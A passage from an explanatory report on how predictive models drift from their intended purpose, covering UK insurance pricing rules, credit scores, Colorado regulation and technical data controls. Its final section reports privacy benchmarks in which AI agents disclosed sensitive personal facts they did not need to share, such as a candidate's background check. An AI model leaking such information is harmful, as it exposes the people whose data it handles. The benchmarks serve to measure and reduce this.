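The rule covered every insurer at once, so the economists had no unaffected group to compare against when estimating its effect on overall prices. Instead, they grouped policies by insurer, seller and type of cover, and used pre-2022 data to measure how steeply each group's margins rose the longer customers stayed. The rule forced a big change in groups where margins had risen steeply and little change where they had been flat. If prices then fell in the steep groups relative to the flat ones, the rule was probably the reason.

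By this method, the rule cut motor premiums by an average of £6.63 per policy, or a little over 1% of the average premium, with a plausible range of £0.68 to £12.59. The saving adds up to about £1.6 billion over ten years, compared with the FCA's forecast of £2.5 billion. The economists found no significant effect in home insurance, where the forecast was £1.7 billion. The method would miss any change that spread to all insurers. For example, firms that had never raised renewal prices might have charged new customers more once their rivals stopped offering cheap introductory deals.

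### More products, with less cover

The FCA had worried that insurers would respond by making their products worse. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the comparison site Go.Compare showing that the number of "essentials" car policies listed there, which are cheaper and cover less, almost tripled after the rule began. Fairer Finance, a consumer group, criticised the FCA for distancing itself from the idea that the rule had sped up this "hollowing out". It pointed out that many car policies no longer include windscreen cover. But it accepted that the rule's effect is hard to separate from inflation's, since inflation would have made people look for cheaper cover anyway.

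The evaluation itself found no significant change in how many policies included common features such as legal services or breakdown cover. But a quarter of the firms in its sample sold no essentials policies up to 2024, so it could easily have missed the trend. It did find that motor customers had to pay a larger part of each claim themselves, while cover limits in home insurance mostly rose. The economists couldn't say whether quality had gone up or down.

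Insurers can also get around the rule by launching new products, because the rule compares prices for the same product. In the earlier example, the insurer could raise the price of its existing policy to £380 for everyone and launch a "Bronze" version at £320 to attract new customers. The customer who doesn't shop around would pay £380, and the insurer would still have followed the rule. A firm can do the same with brands by attracting customers to one with low prices, raising that brand's prices, and then starting again with another. Chan and colleagues describe both strategies but don't estimate how common they are.

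An independent study suggests that something like this happened on a large scale. In *Regulating Inaction*, Coen, Gavazza and colleagues (2026) analysed eight million car insurance enquiries made between 2019 and 2023 through Compare the Market, Britain's largest comparison site for motor insurance. Insurers in the top third by number of existing customers went from offering about four products each to about six, while the other insurers hardly changed their range.

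Pricing also changed when the rule took effect. A product that already had many customers of a certain age, car value and level of cover became much less likely to be the cheapest quote for new customers of the same type. There was no sign of this before the rule. The pattern is consistent with insurers keeping prices high on products with many loyal customers and using other products to compete for new ones.

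The study's best-known result is that, among people who bought a policy and came back to compare prices a year later, the median customer would have paid 40% more by renewing than by taking the cheapest quote. The figure was still over 20% after allowing for the fact that some had originally chosen a more expensive product, perhaps for its features or brand. Customers lost more if their insurer had added a new product in the meantime, and the extra loss came from the price difference between their old product and the insurer's own cheapest one.

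The study shows that staying with the same insurer was still expensive under the rule, and that insurers found a legal way to benefit from customers who stayed. It doesn't show that the rule failed to reduce the cost of loyalty, because the researchers could measure that cost only after the rule began. Before then, an insurer could quote an existing customer less on a comparison site than in the renewal letter, so quotes on the site didn't reliably indicate renewal prices. Part of the 40% may also be unrelated to loyalty, because the median customer saw 64 quotes, and with that many, last year's choice will seldom be the cheapest again.

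Coen and colleagues also found that insurers began withdrawing their cheap introductory offers before 2022. From 2019 to 2021, prices rose faster for the kinds of customers who were unlikely to search again, and then the pattern stabilised. Insurers had known for years that a rule was likely, so loyal customers were already becoming less valuable to them. The FCA's "before" period therefore included some of the change the FCA was trying to measure, so its comparisons may understate the rule's effect.

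### Credit scores in American insurance

American insurers have long used people's borrowing records to predict accidents and damage. FICO introduced credit-based insurance scores in 1993, and within about twelve years they were common among insurers. The scores are data from outside insurance, since they describe how someone repays loans. The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank, reports that around 95% of car insurers use them where the law allows. It lists five states that prohibit or limit their use in setting rates: California, Hawaii, Maryland, Massachusetts and Michigan.

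The scores can matter more than a clean driving record. In Washington State, State Farm charged drivers with perfect records but poor credit 185% more, and American Family charged them 36% more, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2021), which campaigns against the practice. The federation later named credit history and home address among the non-driving factors that most affect car premiums (Consumer Federation of America, 2023).

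Insurers' main defence of the scores is that they predict claims. A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) report, quoted in The Chronicle's *New Rule Forces Washington Residents With Good Credit to Pay More*, found that the scores predict both the number and the total cost of car insurance claims. They also do so within ethnic groups, so they can't be only a stand-in for ethnicity. This suggests that the answer to the test's second question is yes, but nobody has shown a shift away from pricing risk.

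Whether credit scores predict risk in home insurance depends on what "risk" means. In *Pricing Protection*, Blonz, Hossain and colleagues (2026) break expected claims into three parts: the chance of damage, the cost of the damage, and the chance that the owner files a claim for it. They suspect that credit scores mostly predict the last. A family without savings may have to claim for a burst pipe that a richer family would pay to fix. The first family costs the insurer more, so the model works as the insurer intends. But a family that looks after its house as well as its neighbours do might object to a higher premium that reflects its inability to pay for repairs. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the researchers had no claims data for individual households.

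Washington State banned credit-based insurance pricing in 2021, and a court overturned the ban about a year later, which gave researchers a natural experiment. Under the ban, homeowners with low credit scores paid around $175 a year less, while those with high scores paid around $100 more. About 70% of the link between credit scores and premiums disappeared, then soon returned after the ban ended. Few other explanations would fit both changes, so this is some of the strongest causal evidence on any limit on insurers' use of data. The researchers found no effect on how much cover people chose or on whether they kept up their mortgage payments.

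The remaining 30% may reflect other facts that correlate with credit scores, such as past claims or whether someone buys home and car insurance together. Insurers could learn to rely on these more. In the theory of causal influence diagrams, removing one input can make its substitutes more valuable. This ban lasted only a year, so insurers had little time to look for substitutes, and a permanent ban might have a smaller effect.

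The result also covers only home insurance. The same ban would probably shift car premiums in the same direction, but the size of the effect could be quite different. The ban changed how much insurers knew, and therefore who paid, but they were trying to predict the same thing, the cost of claims, before, during and after it.

### Driving data and phone tracking

Cars now record how people drive, which is much more directly related to accident risk than a credit score is. In January 2025, the FTC accused General Motors (GM) of collecting drivers' precise locations and habits, such as hard braking, and selling them to consumer reporting agencies without proper consent. Insurers used the agencies' reports to set premiums or refuse cover. In January 2026, the FTC finalised an order that bars GM from giving such data to these agencies for five years.

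The order binds only GM, and insurers can get similar data elsewhere. In a lawsuit also filed in January 2025, Texas accused the insurer Allstate of gathering driving data from people's phones through software hidden in other companies' apps. The GM case was about consent, so nobody had to work out how premiums changed when the data stopped. The case also isn't evidence that the data led insurers away from pricing risk. A driver who never brakes hard might even lose a discount once insurers stop getting the data.

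Apple's rule on tracking had a much wider reach. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites, and many people refuse. Meta told investors in early 2022 that the change would reduce its revenue that year by about $10 billion, but this was Meta's own estimate, and it was openly fighting the rule. Its later experiment with off-site data is better evidence that advertising becomes less effective without that data.

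Some apps soon used workarounds. In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Kollnig and colleagues compared two versions of 1,759 iPhone apps, from before and after the rule. Apple's advertising identifier had become harder to get, but the apps contained about as many tracking tools as before. The researchers also found nine apps using a shared identifier that a company's servers computed from details of the phone, which Apple forbids. An advertiser's system still earns money by predicting who will buy, so there is still a strong incentive to find other ways of recognising people.

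### Colorado's duty to govern and test

Colorado passed a law in 2021 barring insurers from using external consumer data in ways that unfairly discriminate. The rules implementing it, in the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1*, first applied to life insurers in November 2023. The state extended them to car and health insurers in October 2025.

The regulation defines external data broadly, as information that insurers use "to supplement or supplant traditional underwriting factors". Its examples include credit scores, shopping habits, social media, education and court records. The list for car insurers also includes driving data, such as GM's. Health insurers do not have to count medical records as external data.

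Insurers may use all of this, but they must keep records and answer for what they do. Several of the duties would help someone looking for objective creep:

- make sure that external data are "credible, relevant, and appropriate" for the intended purpose of the data or the model
- keep an up-to-date inventory of every external data source and every model that uses one, with its purpose and outputs
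- explain any material change to that inventory
- monitor how the models perform, including whether they drift over time

An insurer that added shopping records to a model would have to record the change and the reason for it. This requirement comes closer than anything in European privacy law to making a company notice when new data might change what a model tracks. Insurers can't avoid it by buying from a vendor, because they remain responsible for the models they buy. The regulation also requires each company's board to oversee the process.

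The weak point is testing, because insurers have to describe the quantitative tests they use to detect unfair discrimination, but the state has to specify those tests first. The state released a draft for life insurers in September 2023, and the industry's trade body proposed its own version in June 2024, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). Neither had become a rule by the time the first reports were due.

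The state therefore excused life insurers from describing any tests in their reports for 2024 and 2025. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) said that later reports would be expected to include these descriptions. In June 2026, however, the Division reissued the bulletin and excused life, car and health insurers until it adopts a testing standard, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. This was three weeks before car and health insurers' first full reports were due. Five years after the law passed, Colorado was still checking whether insurers had procedures and had no agreed way to check what their models did.

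Even a finished standard might miss objective creep, because the regulation's tests are meant to detect discrimination by race. A model that charged loyal customers more could pass those tests if loyalty didn't vary much by race.

There is also no public evidence on whether the rules have changed prices or models. Insurers file summaries of up to ten pages, and the law limits what the state may disclose from them. A researcher could still compare car premiums in Colorado with those in neighbouring states before and after October 2025, much as Blonz and colleagues did for Washington. If insurers dropped doubtful data, the link between premiums and factors such as credit scores should have weakened.

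### Matching the rule to the shift

When a company deliberately shifts a system's objective, limiting the system's output is the most effective way to influence that objective. Insurers charge loyal customers more because it is profitable, and the British rule made it less profitable. The rule applies whatever data the insurer has, so a new source of data doesn't create a new loophole, whereas bans on inputs have to be extended to every substitute. The flatter margins after 2022 are fairly good evidence that insurers moved back towards pricing risk, although they come from the regulator's own descriptive analysis. The evidence that customers as a whole pay less is weak for car insurance, and there is none for home insurance. There is good evidence that insurers adapted by adding products.

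The FCA could write such a rule because it could use the prices insurers quote to new customers every day as a benchmark. Anyone with the data can compare these with renewal prices. A similar rule would be much harder to write for a shift in objective that an AI system has learned. For example, a regulator couldn't require a tool that ranks patients by future spending to match a ranking by actual need, because there is no such ranking.

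In those cases, a ban on an input may be the only practical limit, if there is reason to think the input skews the model's results. The Washington study shows that such a ban can quickly change who pays. It doesn't show that a ban makes a model better at its purpose, because insurers and their critics disagree about what a premium is for. Colorado's approach is the least proven of the three so far, but it could in principle catch both learned and chosen shifts, because the state asks insurers to state a purpose and explain each change.

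## Tests of technical controls on data pipelines and predictive models

A legal limit on data has little effect until someone builds it into the software that stores the data and trains the models. Engineers can do this by leaving out an input, collecting less data, checking the purpose of every use, correcting the label, or removing data from a finished model. Published tests of these controls mostly measure accuracy, privacy or computing resources used, and seldom measure how well a model's predictions still match the intended outcome.

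The arrest example by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues can fill part of that gap, because its equations give the exact effect of each control. In it, a model trained to predict arrests gains data on people's neighbourhoods, which affect policing but not behaviour. All figures for this example are new calculations from those equations.

### Leaving inputs out

Deleting a feature before training is the simplest control, and it is meant to stop a learned shift. In the arrest example, deleting the neighbourhood feature raises the correlation between the scores and future behaviour from 0.03 to 0.16. But deletion works only if the remaining features don't reveal the neighbourhood.

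In *Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) tested how much other features reveal about an excluded one, using Boston mortgage applications with more than 40 variables each. Gillis removed the applicant's age and trained a model to predict from the other variables whether the applicant was older than the local median. The AUC was 0.84 for age and 0.90 for marital status. Lenders have long used most of the predictors, so a lender with shopping or browsing data could probably predict these traits more accurately.

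The test shows that the information is still in the data, but not that a lending model uses it. Gillis used real applications but had to simulate which borrowers defaulted, so the study can't measure how much real loan prices depend on a reconstructed age.

Whether a model will use the information depends on why the removed feature was predictive. Sometimes the feature only stands in for something else, as when race predicts default because it correlates with wealth. A lender with good data on wealth then has less use for race. But if the feature itself affects the label, Gillis argues, richer data only make the feature easier to recover. In the arrest example, neighbourhood affects the label because heavier policing directly causes more arrests, so a model trained on arrests will use any good substitute for neighbourhood.

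Suppose the developers delete neighbourhood but keep a substitute, such as type of housing, that is connected with arrests and behaviour only through neighbourhood. The table shows how the scores change with the quality of the substitute.

| What the model has besides past arrests | Correlation with future arrests | Correlation with future behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| A substitute that correlates with neighbourhood at 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
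| A substitute that correlates with neighbourhood at 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Neighbourhood itself | 0.41 | 0.03 |

With the better substitute, deleting neighbourhood avoids only about a quarter of the damage. With the weaker one, it avoids more than 60%.

Real exclusions have fallen between these extremes. Washington's ban on credit-based insurance pricing and the removal of social and economic features from clinic scheduling each eliminated most but not all of the effect. An operator can get some idea beforehand of whether an exclusion will work by repeating Gillis's test, which needs no record of the intended outcome. If the other inputs can't predict the deleted feature, the deletion will probably work.

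Lenders sometimes leave out postcodes because they can act as substitutes for a protected characteristic, and legal scholars have proposed banning any input that correlates highly with one. Gillis objects that nobody has a workable definition of a substitute, and that a combination of ordinary variables can reveal more than a postcode does. A regulator could allow only inputs from an approved list, but that would make predictions less accurate, and the approved inputs could still act as substitutes.

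Excluding data can also backfire. In another simulation, Gillis assumed that ability lowers the risk of default, that the lender sees only whether people went to college, and that colleges discriminate against minority applicants. A model without race treated the lack of a degree as the same sign of risk for everyone and overstated the risk of minority borrowers. Adding race brought the predictions for the two groups closer together. In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Jann Spiess had similarly found that restricting a pricing model's inputs sometimes widened price gaps.

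### Collecting less data

Many privacy laws require data minimisation. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of minimisation in machine learning, describes it as collecting "only the data strictly necessary for a given task". To apply this to a model, an engineer needs a numerical measure of what is "necessary", and researchers have usually used the model's performance.

Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, propose a rule for when to stop. It relies on a common pattern in machine learning. A model with very little data performs badly, then improves steadily as the data grow, and finally levels off. The operator works through a cycle:

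1. Collect a small batch of data, such as 2% of what is available.
2. Train the model on samples of different sizes and measure its error on each.
3. Fit a curve to the results, with a separate piece for each of the three phases.
4. Stop if the slope of the curve shows that more data would reduce the error by less than a chosen threshold. Otherwise, collect another batch.

The rule for when to stop collecting data was tested on systems that predict how people will rate films and local businesses. In one test on business ratings, it stopped collection at about 41% of the available data, close to the ideal point of 42% calculated with full knowledge of the results. With a conventional single-piece curve, collection stopped at 62% because the curve projected the steep middle phase too far ahead.

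The rule worked less well for individuals. Extra data sometimes made predictions worse for a particular user, and methods that choose the most informative data collected far more data from some users than from others.

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, start with a full dataset and remove as much as they can. Their method decides separately for each fact about each person, so it might keep one customer's age and another's job. Formally, it looks for the smallest set of entries that keeps the rise in the model's error within a limit, α:

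minimise the number of entries kept, subject to (error after minimisation) − (error with all data) ≤ α

In a test on records of 11,162 bank customers from a telemarketing campaign, keeping 18.75% of the data reduced accuracy by 2%, and keeping 6.25% reduced it by 5%. This is good evidence that companies often hold far more data than their models need.

It is weaker evidence that the data these methods keep are the necessary ones. Ganesh and colleagues ran one method on the bank data five times from different random starts, removing three quarters of the entries each time. No two of the resulting datasets overlapped by more than 25.51%. Removed values could also often be recovered from their correlations with the remaining data. After removing about 80% of the data from a collection of handwritten digits, the researchers could still match nearly every image to its original. When they changed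 the method to favour removing the most identifying features, they more than halved this re-identification risk for the same loss of accuracy.

Neither rule is designed to prevent objective creep, because both treat the measured objective as the purpose. Shanmugam and colleagues write that the objective used to train the model "translates to the processing purpose". Ganesh and colleagues interpret relevance as a requirement to keep only data that contribute to the model's performance. If the label is biased, the data that cause a shift can be the most useful by this standard.

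In the arrest example, adding neighbourhood cuts squared error on arrests by 12%, so an operator who follows the stopping rule would have a good reason to collect it. Minimisation then makes matters worse:

| Inputs | Squared error on future arrests | Correlation with future behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.835 | 0.03 |
| Past arrests only | 0.950 | 0.16 |
| Neighbourhood only | 0.840 | 0 |

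An operator with both features who could accept a 1% increase in error would delete people's arrest records and keep the data on their neighbourhoods. The model would then hold half as many facts about each person, and its scores would have no relation to what that person is likely to do.

The problem is the choice of performance measure, and the stopping rule works with any measure. If the operator had recorded the intended outcome for some people, it could apply the rule to the error in predicting that outcome. Adding neighbourhood raises that error, so the operator would have no reason to collect neighbourhood data.

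Like purpose limitation, data minimisation could still help by keeping out datasets from other domains. It does not prevent a deliberate change of objective, because an insurer that has decided to predict loyalty would keep whatever data predict loyalty.

### Checking the purpose of each use

Ordinary access control checks who is asking for data and what they want to open. A hospital might use it to let nurses, but not porters, read patient files. It has no control over what people do with the data afterwards. Usage control continues to check while someone uses the data, and can withdraw permission if circumstances change. Neither normally checks why the person wants the data, which is the main question in purpose limitation.

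Researchers have been designing access controls that consider the purpose of a request for about twenty years. Usually an administrator writes a list or hierarchy of permitted purposes, and the software compares each request with it. Requests are hard to judge when their purpose isn't on the list but might be compatible with one that is.

van Binsbergen, Steketee and colleagues (2025), in *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control*, leave those cases to people. Their design contains two kinds of knowledge. Programmers write the general rules of the GDPR in a language made for reasoning about norms, for example that a legal obligation can justify processing. Privacy experts then supply the facts and judgements for each case, such as whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. From these, the software tries to build an argument that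 a particular use is lawful. If it succeeds, it issues an authorisation. If it fails, the experts can see which step is missing. Their judgements can expire, so that someone has to review them periodically.

This helps investigators because it leaves a record of who judged two purposes compatible and when. Such a record would have been valuable in the dispute over CRIF's use of marketing addresses. But the software depends on the experts' answers. If a credit agency's own expert enters "compatible" for marketing addresses, the software will build a valid argument on a false premise. Van Binsbergen and colleagues assess the design against requirements they drew from the GDPR. This is a reasonable test of a design, but it can't show how often the software would prevent misuse in a working organisation.

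Meta has deployed something similar on a very large scale. Its Policy Zones system, which Meta (2024) introduced in an engineering post, attaches labels to data and carries them into everything derived from the data. Meta (2025) explains how this works in the data warehouse that supplies its analytics and AI training:

1. An engineer labels a dataset, for example the delivery times of messages, as messaging data. A central file lists the purposes for which staff may use data with that label.
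2. When someone runs a query, the software analyses it to find out which datasets it reads and where the results will go.
3. The software blocks the query if its purpose isn't on the list or if the destination lacks the label.
4. The results keep the label, so the same checks apply to the next query that uses them.

The labels also carry over when data is used for training. A spam filter trained on message delivery records receives the messaging label, as do any intermediate files. If engineers later train the finished model further, the software checks that use too. Within one company, this comes close to the purpose-bound models that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the law to require.

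Meta reports that the system analyses tens of millions of data flows a day and makes trillions of consent checks an hour. These figures measure the system's workload, but evidence of prevention would have to show how often it stops a forbidden use and how often it misses one. An auditor could measure this by planting forbidden queries without telling the engineers and counting how many get through. Meta reports no such test in either of its posts.

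The company is fairly open about the gaps:

- Some programs process data in ways the software can't analyse. For these, Meta has gone back to keeping the data physically separate.
- Some systems had not yet adopted Policy Zones in 2024 and still relied on older checks written into individual programs, which Meta itself calls fragile.
- New restrictions start in a logging mode, in which the software records violations without blocking them. Engineers turn on blocking once they have dealt with the violations.
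- Engineers can override the label that the software infers for a training job.

Another problem is label creep. If everything derived from messaging data keeps its label, even a harmless total can end up restricted, and the restrictions eventually spread through the whole warehouse. Meta therefore allows data to be reclassified, which stops the label from spreading. Reclassification can be based on a mathematical technique that hides individuals or on a routine review by a human expert. The system would be unusable without it, but each reclassification removes protection because someone judged that it could be removed.

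Engineers at Meta have described how hard Policy Zones was to build, and few organisations that hold sensitive data have Meta's engineering budget. *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025) lists label creep and reclassification among the main challenges. *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025) discusses three early approaches whose gaps forced a redesign: passing policies automatically from service to service, using one policy for every requirement, and running all checks at a single point.

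Even flawless enforcement would stop only some kinds of objective creep. It could keep marketing addresses out of a credit model and so prevent any learned shift they would cause. It would not have helped with Epic's sepsis model, because the doctors' orders and the predictions both serve patient care, so every check would pass. It can stop a chosen shift only if the stated purpose is narrow enough. An insurer chooses the label for its own data, and if it chooses "for pricing" rather than "for estimating claims", which would allow the software to block such a use, staff can still use the data to predict which customers are too loyal to leave.

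### Correcting the label

All the controls so far restrict data. A developer can instead keep the data and change what the model is trained to predict, which addresses a learned shift in objective at its source. The best evidence comes from the care management tool that Obermeyer and colleagues audited, where training the model to predict a different outcome removed most of the measured racial bias without new limits on data.

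That was possible because hospitals already had records of illness. Where the intended outcome is expensive to record, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues advise recording it for a small sample. The sample may be too small to train a model, but developers can still use it to learn which features help and which do harm.

If nobody can record the outcome at all, a developer can try to model how the label came about. Mikhaeil and colleagues call this a measurement model. For the arrest example, it assumes that

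arrests = a × neighbourhood + g × behaviour + random error

and that people's behaviour persists to some degree from one period to the next. Here a is the effect of policing and g is the effect of behaviour, both equal to 0.4 in the example. The idea is to subtract the part of someone's record that comes from policing, so that what remains is a better guide to what they did.

In a simplified version, subtracting 0.4 × neighbourhood from each person's arrest record gives a score that correlates with future behaviour at 0.17, slightly better than the 0.16 from ignoring neighbourhood. Any coefficient between 0 and 0.8 ranks people at least as well as leaving neighbourhood out. This supports the claim by Mikhaeil and colleagues that modelling the label can help more than dropping a feature in cases where dropping it would help. The extra gain is small here, though, and most of the improvement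 comes from no longer adding neighbourhood with the wrong sign.

The example also makes the task easier by assuming that neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour. In reality, an area may have more arrests because it has more police, more crime or both, and arrest records alone can't separate these explanations. Mikhaeil and colleagues say that their model needs strong outside information about how neighbourhood affects behaviour, how behaviour affects arrests, and how much behaviour varies. Without it, they recommend trying a range of values to see how much the predictions change. Large changes would be a good reason not to use the tool.

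For diabetes, Mikhaeil and colleagues took the outside information from public health research on undiagnosed cases. They assumed that people without health insurance need more severe symptoms before they get a diagnosis, and used the research to estimate the difference. Their predictions were more accurate and more equitable than those of a model trained directly on diagnoses. They also assumed that nobody receives a false diagnosis. They present the work as an illustration of the method, not a study of a tool in use.

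None of this helps with a chosen shift, because the operator already has the label it wants.

### Unlearning and deleting models

Developers sometimes discover a problem only after training and need to remove the influence of particular records from the finished model, which is called machine unlearning. The reliable method is to delete the records and train again from the start, but this can be very expensive for a large model. Developers can reduce the cost by dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each part and combining their predictions, so that they have to retrain only the model that used the deleted records. Cheaper methods adjust the finished model so that it behaves roughly as if it had been trained without the records. It is hard to verify that these methods have worked, because a model trained without a few records would often look almost the same as one trained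 with them.

Unlearning suits a person who wants their own data removed, but not the problem of objective creep, because the harmful pattern normally comes from everyone's data. If a developer removes one person's records from an arrest model, the model still gives higher scores to people from heavily policed areas, including that person. To remove the pattern, the developer would have to delete the neighbourhood field for everyone and retrain. This is equivalent to leaving out an input, and it fails in the same way if the remaining data contain a good substitute for neighbourhood.

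Regulators can go further and order a company to delete the whole model, as the Federal Trade Commission did with Everalbum's face recognition models. Deletion ends the use of that model, and the prospect of losing expensive work may deter companies from taking data unlawfully. But a company can reproduce the shift by training a new model on the same biased label with lawfully obtained data.

The old model can also affect its replacement through the records it helped to create. If a child welfare tool's scores have led to removals, those removals stay in the county's files after the tool is retired, and a new model trained on the files will learn partly from decisions influenced by the old one's scores. Other models can also derive from the original, such as systems built by training it further. An organisation that carries labels from data into models, as Meta does, would at least have a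 way to find them.

### A release check with about 400 cases

An operator who can record the intended outcome for a few hundred people can test directly for a shift before releasing a new version of a model. In the arrest example, adding neighbourhood raises the correlation between scores and future arrests from 0.22 to 0.41, so the new version would look better in the operator's ordinary tests. But the release check measures the correlation between scores and behaviour, which falls from 0.16 to 0.03.

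The operator draws a random sample of the people the tool will score, leaving out anyone whose data it used in training. It scores each person with both versions, records the intended outcome, and tests whether the two correlations differ. The required sample size is approximately

n = 3 + (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2(1 − c) / (z₁ − z₂)²

The calculation goes as follows:

1. Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], turns a correlation r into a number whose sampling error is close to normal. It gives z₁ = 0.1614 for 0.16 and z₂ = 0.0300 for 0.03, a difference of 0.1314.
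2. Both versions score the same people, so a lucky or unlucky sample affects both correlations in a similar way. The term c measures how closely these errors move together. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.55, and the standard large-sample formula for correlations that share a variable gives c = 0.55 as well.
3. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.
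4. The result is 3 + 7.84 × 0.90 / 0.0173, or about 412 people.

As a check, a sample of 412 people gives a standard error of √(0.90/409) = 0.047. The expected difference is 2.80 standard errors, which exceeds the threshold of 1.96 by the 0.84 needed for 80% power. The approximation assumes a large sample and roughly normal scores and outcomes. An operator with a rare yes-or-no outcome should simulate the test instead, and would probably need more people.

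Scoring the same people with both versions takes much less work than using a separate sample for each, which would require about 910 people per version. Smaller shifts require more people to detect. If the new feature were only the weaker substitute for neighbourhood, the correlation would fall from 0.16 to 0.11, and the check would require about 1,200 people.

A hospital could probably afford to have clinicians assess 412 randomly chosen patients for their need for extra care, without seeing either score. For crime, a reliable record of who offended can't be obtained at any price. The check also works only if the new measure is free of the old bias. If clinicians judged need mainly from past diagnoses, they would again miss patients who rarely see a doctor.

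The check could catch a shift the operator chose as well as one the model learned, provided someone other than the operator defines the intended outcome. It should also measure squared error, because a correlation measures only how well a model ranks people and would miss scores that are uniformly too high.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. One check in five will miss a real fall in the correlation from 0.16 to 0.03. If the two versions did equally well in a sample of 412, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would still extend about 0.09 either way, so the true correlation could have fallen by more than half. If the two sets of scores still correlated at 0.55, an operator would need about 7,850 people to have an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of more than 0.03 when there had been no fall.

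## Tests of AI assistants and agents that can reach many data sources

The models in earlier sections have a fixed list of inputs, so an operator can test the effect of adding a new one, but AI assistants have no such list. An assistant runs on a language model, which writes text in response to a prompt that can include the user's emails, files, medical records, purchases and notes from past conversations. Many assistants are also agents, meaning the model picks a software tool, reads the result and then picks the next step. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a proposal for protecting privacy in such systems, points out that nobody knows in advance which documents an agent will read.

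Suppose someone asks an agent to move a dental appointment. The agent searches the calendar, finds a clash with a visit to a divorce lawyer, and writes to the dentist. The message could refer only to "another appointment" or mention the divorce. The agent can't do the task without the calendar, so limits on data use must also apply to later steps, such as writing the message.

Outside data usually shift a predictive model through training, but an assistant can behave differently from one request to the next because of what it has just read, even though its weights stay the same.

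Webber, in *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, argues that organisations should decide beforehand which data an agent needs. A purchasing agent, for example, might need a supplier's risk score but not its entire litigation files. This restores something like feature selection for each type of task. The approach suits an agent with a narrow job better than a general assistant, whose users can ask for anything.

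### From contextual integrity to test cases

Most privacy tests for agents build on contextual integrity, which Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It describes a flow of information by five features:

- the person the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the sender passes it on, such as in confidence

All five have to fit the norms of the setting. A patient who tells a doctor about depression expects the doctor to keep it confidential. If the doctor tells the patient's landlord, the information is the same but the recipient and the terms have changed.

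To turn this into a test, researchers need a right answer for each flow. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, produced such answers in bulk:

1. They used a language model to invent people, with an average of 147 facts about each person's health, money, relationships and so on.
2. They wrote tasks that each had a recipient, such as applying to a loan officer for a bank loan.
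3. They had GPT-5 label each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task, from the viewpoints of someone strict about privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. They kept a label only if all three viewpoints agreed.
4. They gave a model all the facts about a person along with a task, and had another model check which facts appeared in the message it wrote.

The violation score is the share of facts that a model revealed inappropriately at least once across all tasks, with five attempts at each task. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that the model included. GPT-4o had the lowest violation score, 15%, but also the lowest completeness, 44%. Qwen-3 32B scored 69% for violations and 58% for completeness, and GPT-5 scored 25% and 57%.

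Newer models have replaced these, but the results still show how violations can accumulate. GPT-5 inappropriately revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40, and the figure reached 25% only with five attempts at each task. A test with a single request would therefore have found almost no violations, while a person who used GPT-5 for years might have encountered more.

GPT-5 also disclosed facts that it had itself labelled as inappropriate to share. PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark, had found something similar. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model's answers to questions about privacy poorly predict what it does as an agent.

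### What current agents disclose

Later benchmarks therefore have agents carry out whole tasks. AgentDAM (2025) tests whether agents that browse the web use or disclose personal data unnecessarily, and AgentCIBench (2026) covers agents that operate a computer with six applications. The most recent results come from *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which in October tested 12 combinations of a model and an agent framework, the software that connects a model to its tools.

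The test has 936 tasks in 11 simulated applications, including Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and WhatsApp. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a job candidate, based on emails and shared documents. GPT-6 Astra found a sensitive background check in the documents and sent details of it to the hiring manager, who didn't need them. None of the instructions request protected information, and the agent can complete every task without disclosing any. But many of the instructions invite oversharing, for example by asking for a message that the recipient can understand without further reading.

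| Model and framework | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
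| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

Guo and colleagues first ran each task on another agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and kept only the tasks in which it leaked something, so these figures don't estimate how often agents leak data in ordinary offices. The differences between agents are more informative, although this filter may have put OpenAI's other models at a disadvantage. The agent that leaked least completed nearly as many tasks as the one that leaked most, so avoiding leaks need not greatly reduce how many tasks an agent completes when those tasks don't require the protected data.

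The framework a model runs in also affects how often it leaks information. The share of tasks in which Claude Opus 5 leaked was 11 percentage points higher under OpenClaw than under Claude Code, so a privacy score measured in one framework can mislead a company that runs the model in another.

Repeated runs exposed leaks in more tasks. Over five runs, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in 46% of tasks. If every task had the same 32.5% chance of a leak on each run, that figure would be about 86%. Most of its leaks must therefore come from the same tasks each time, so a developer could find many of them by testing before release.

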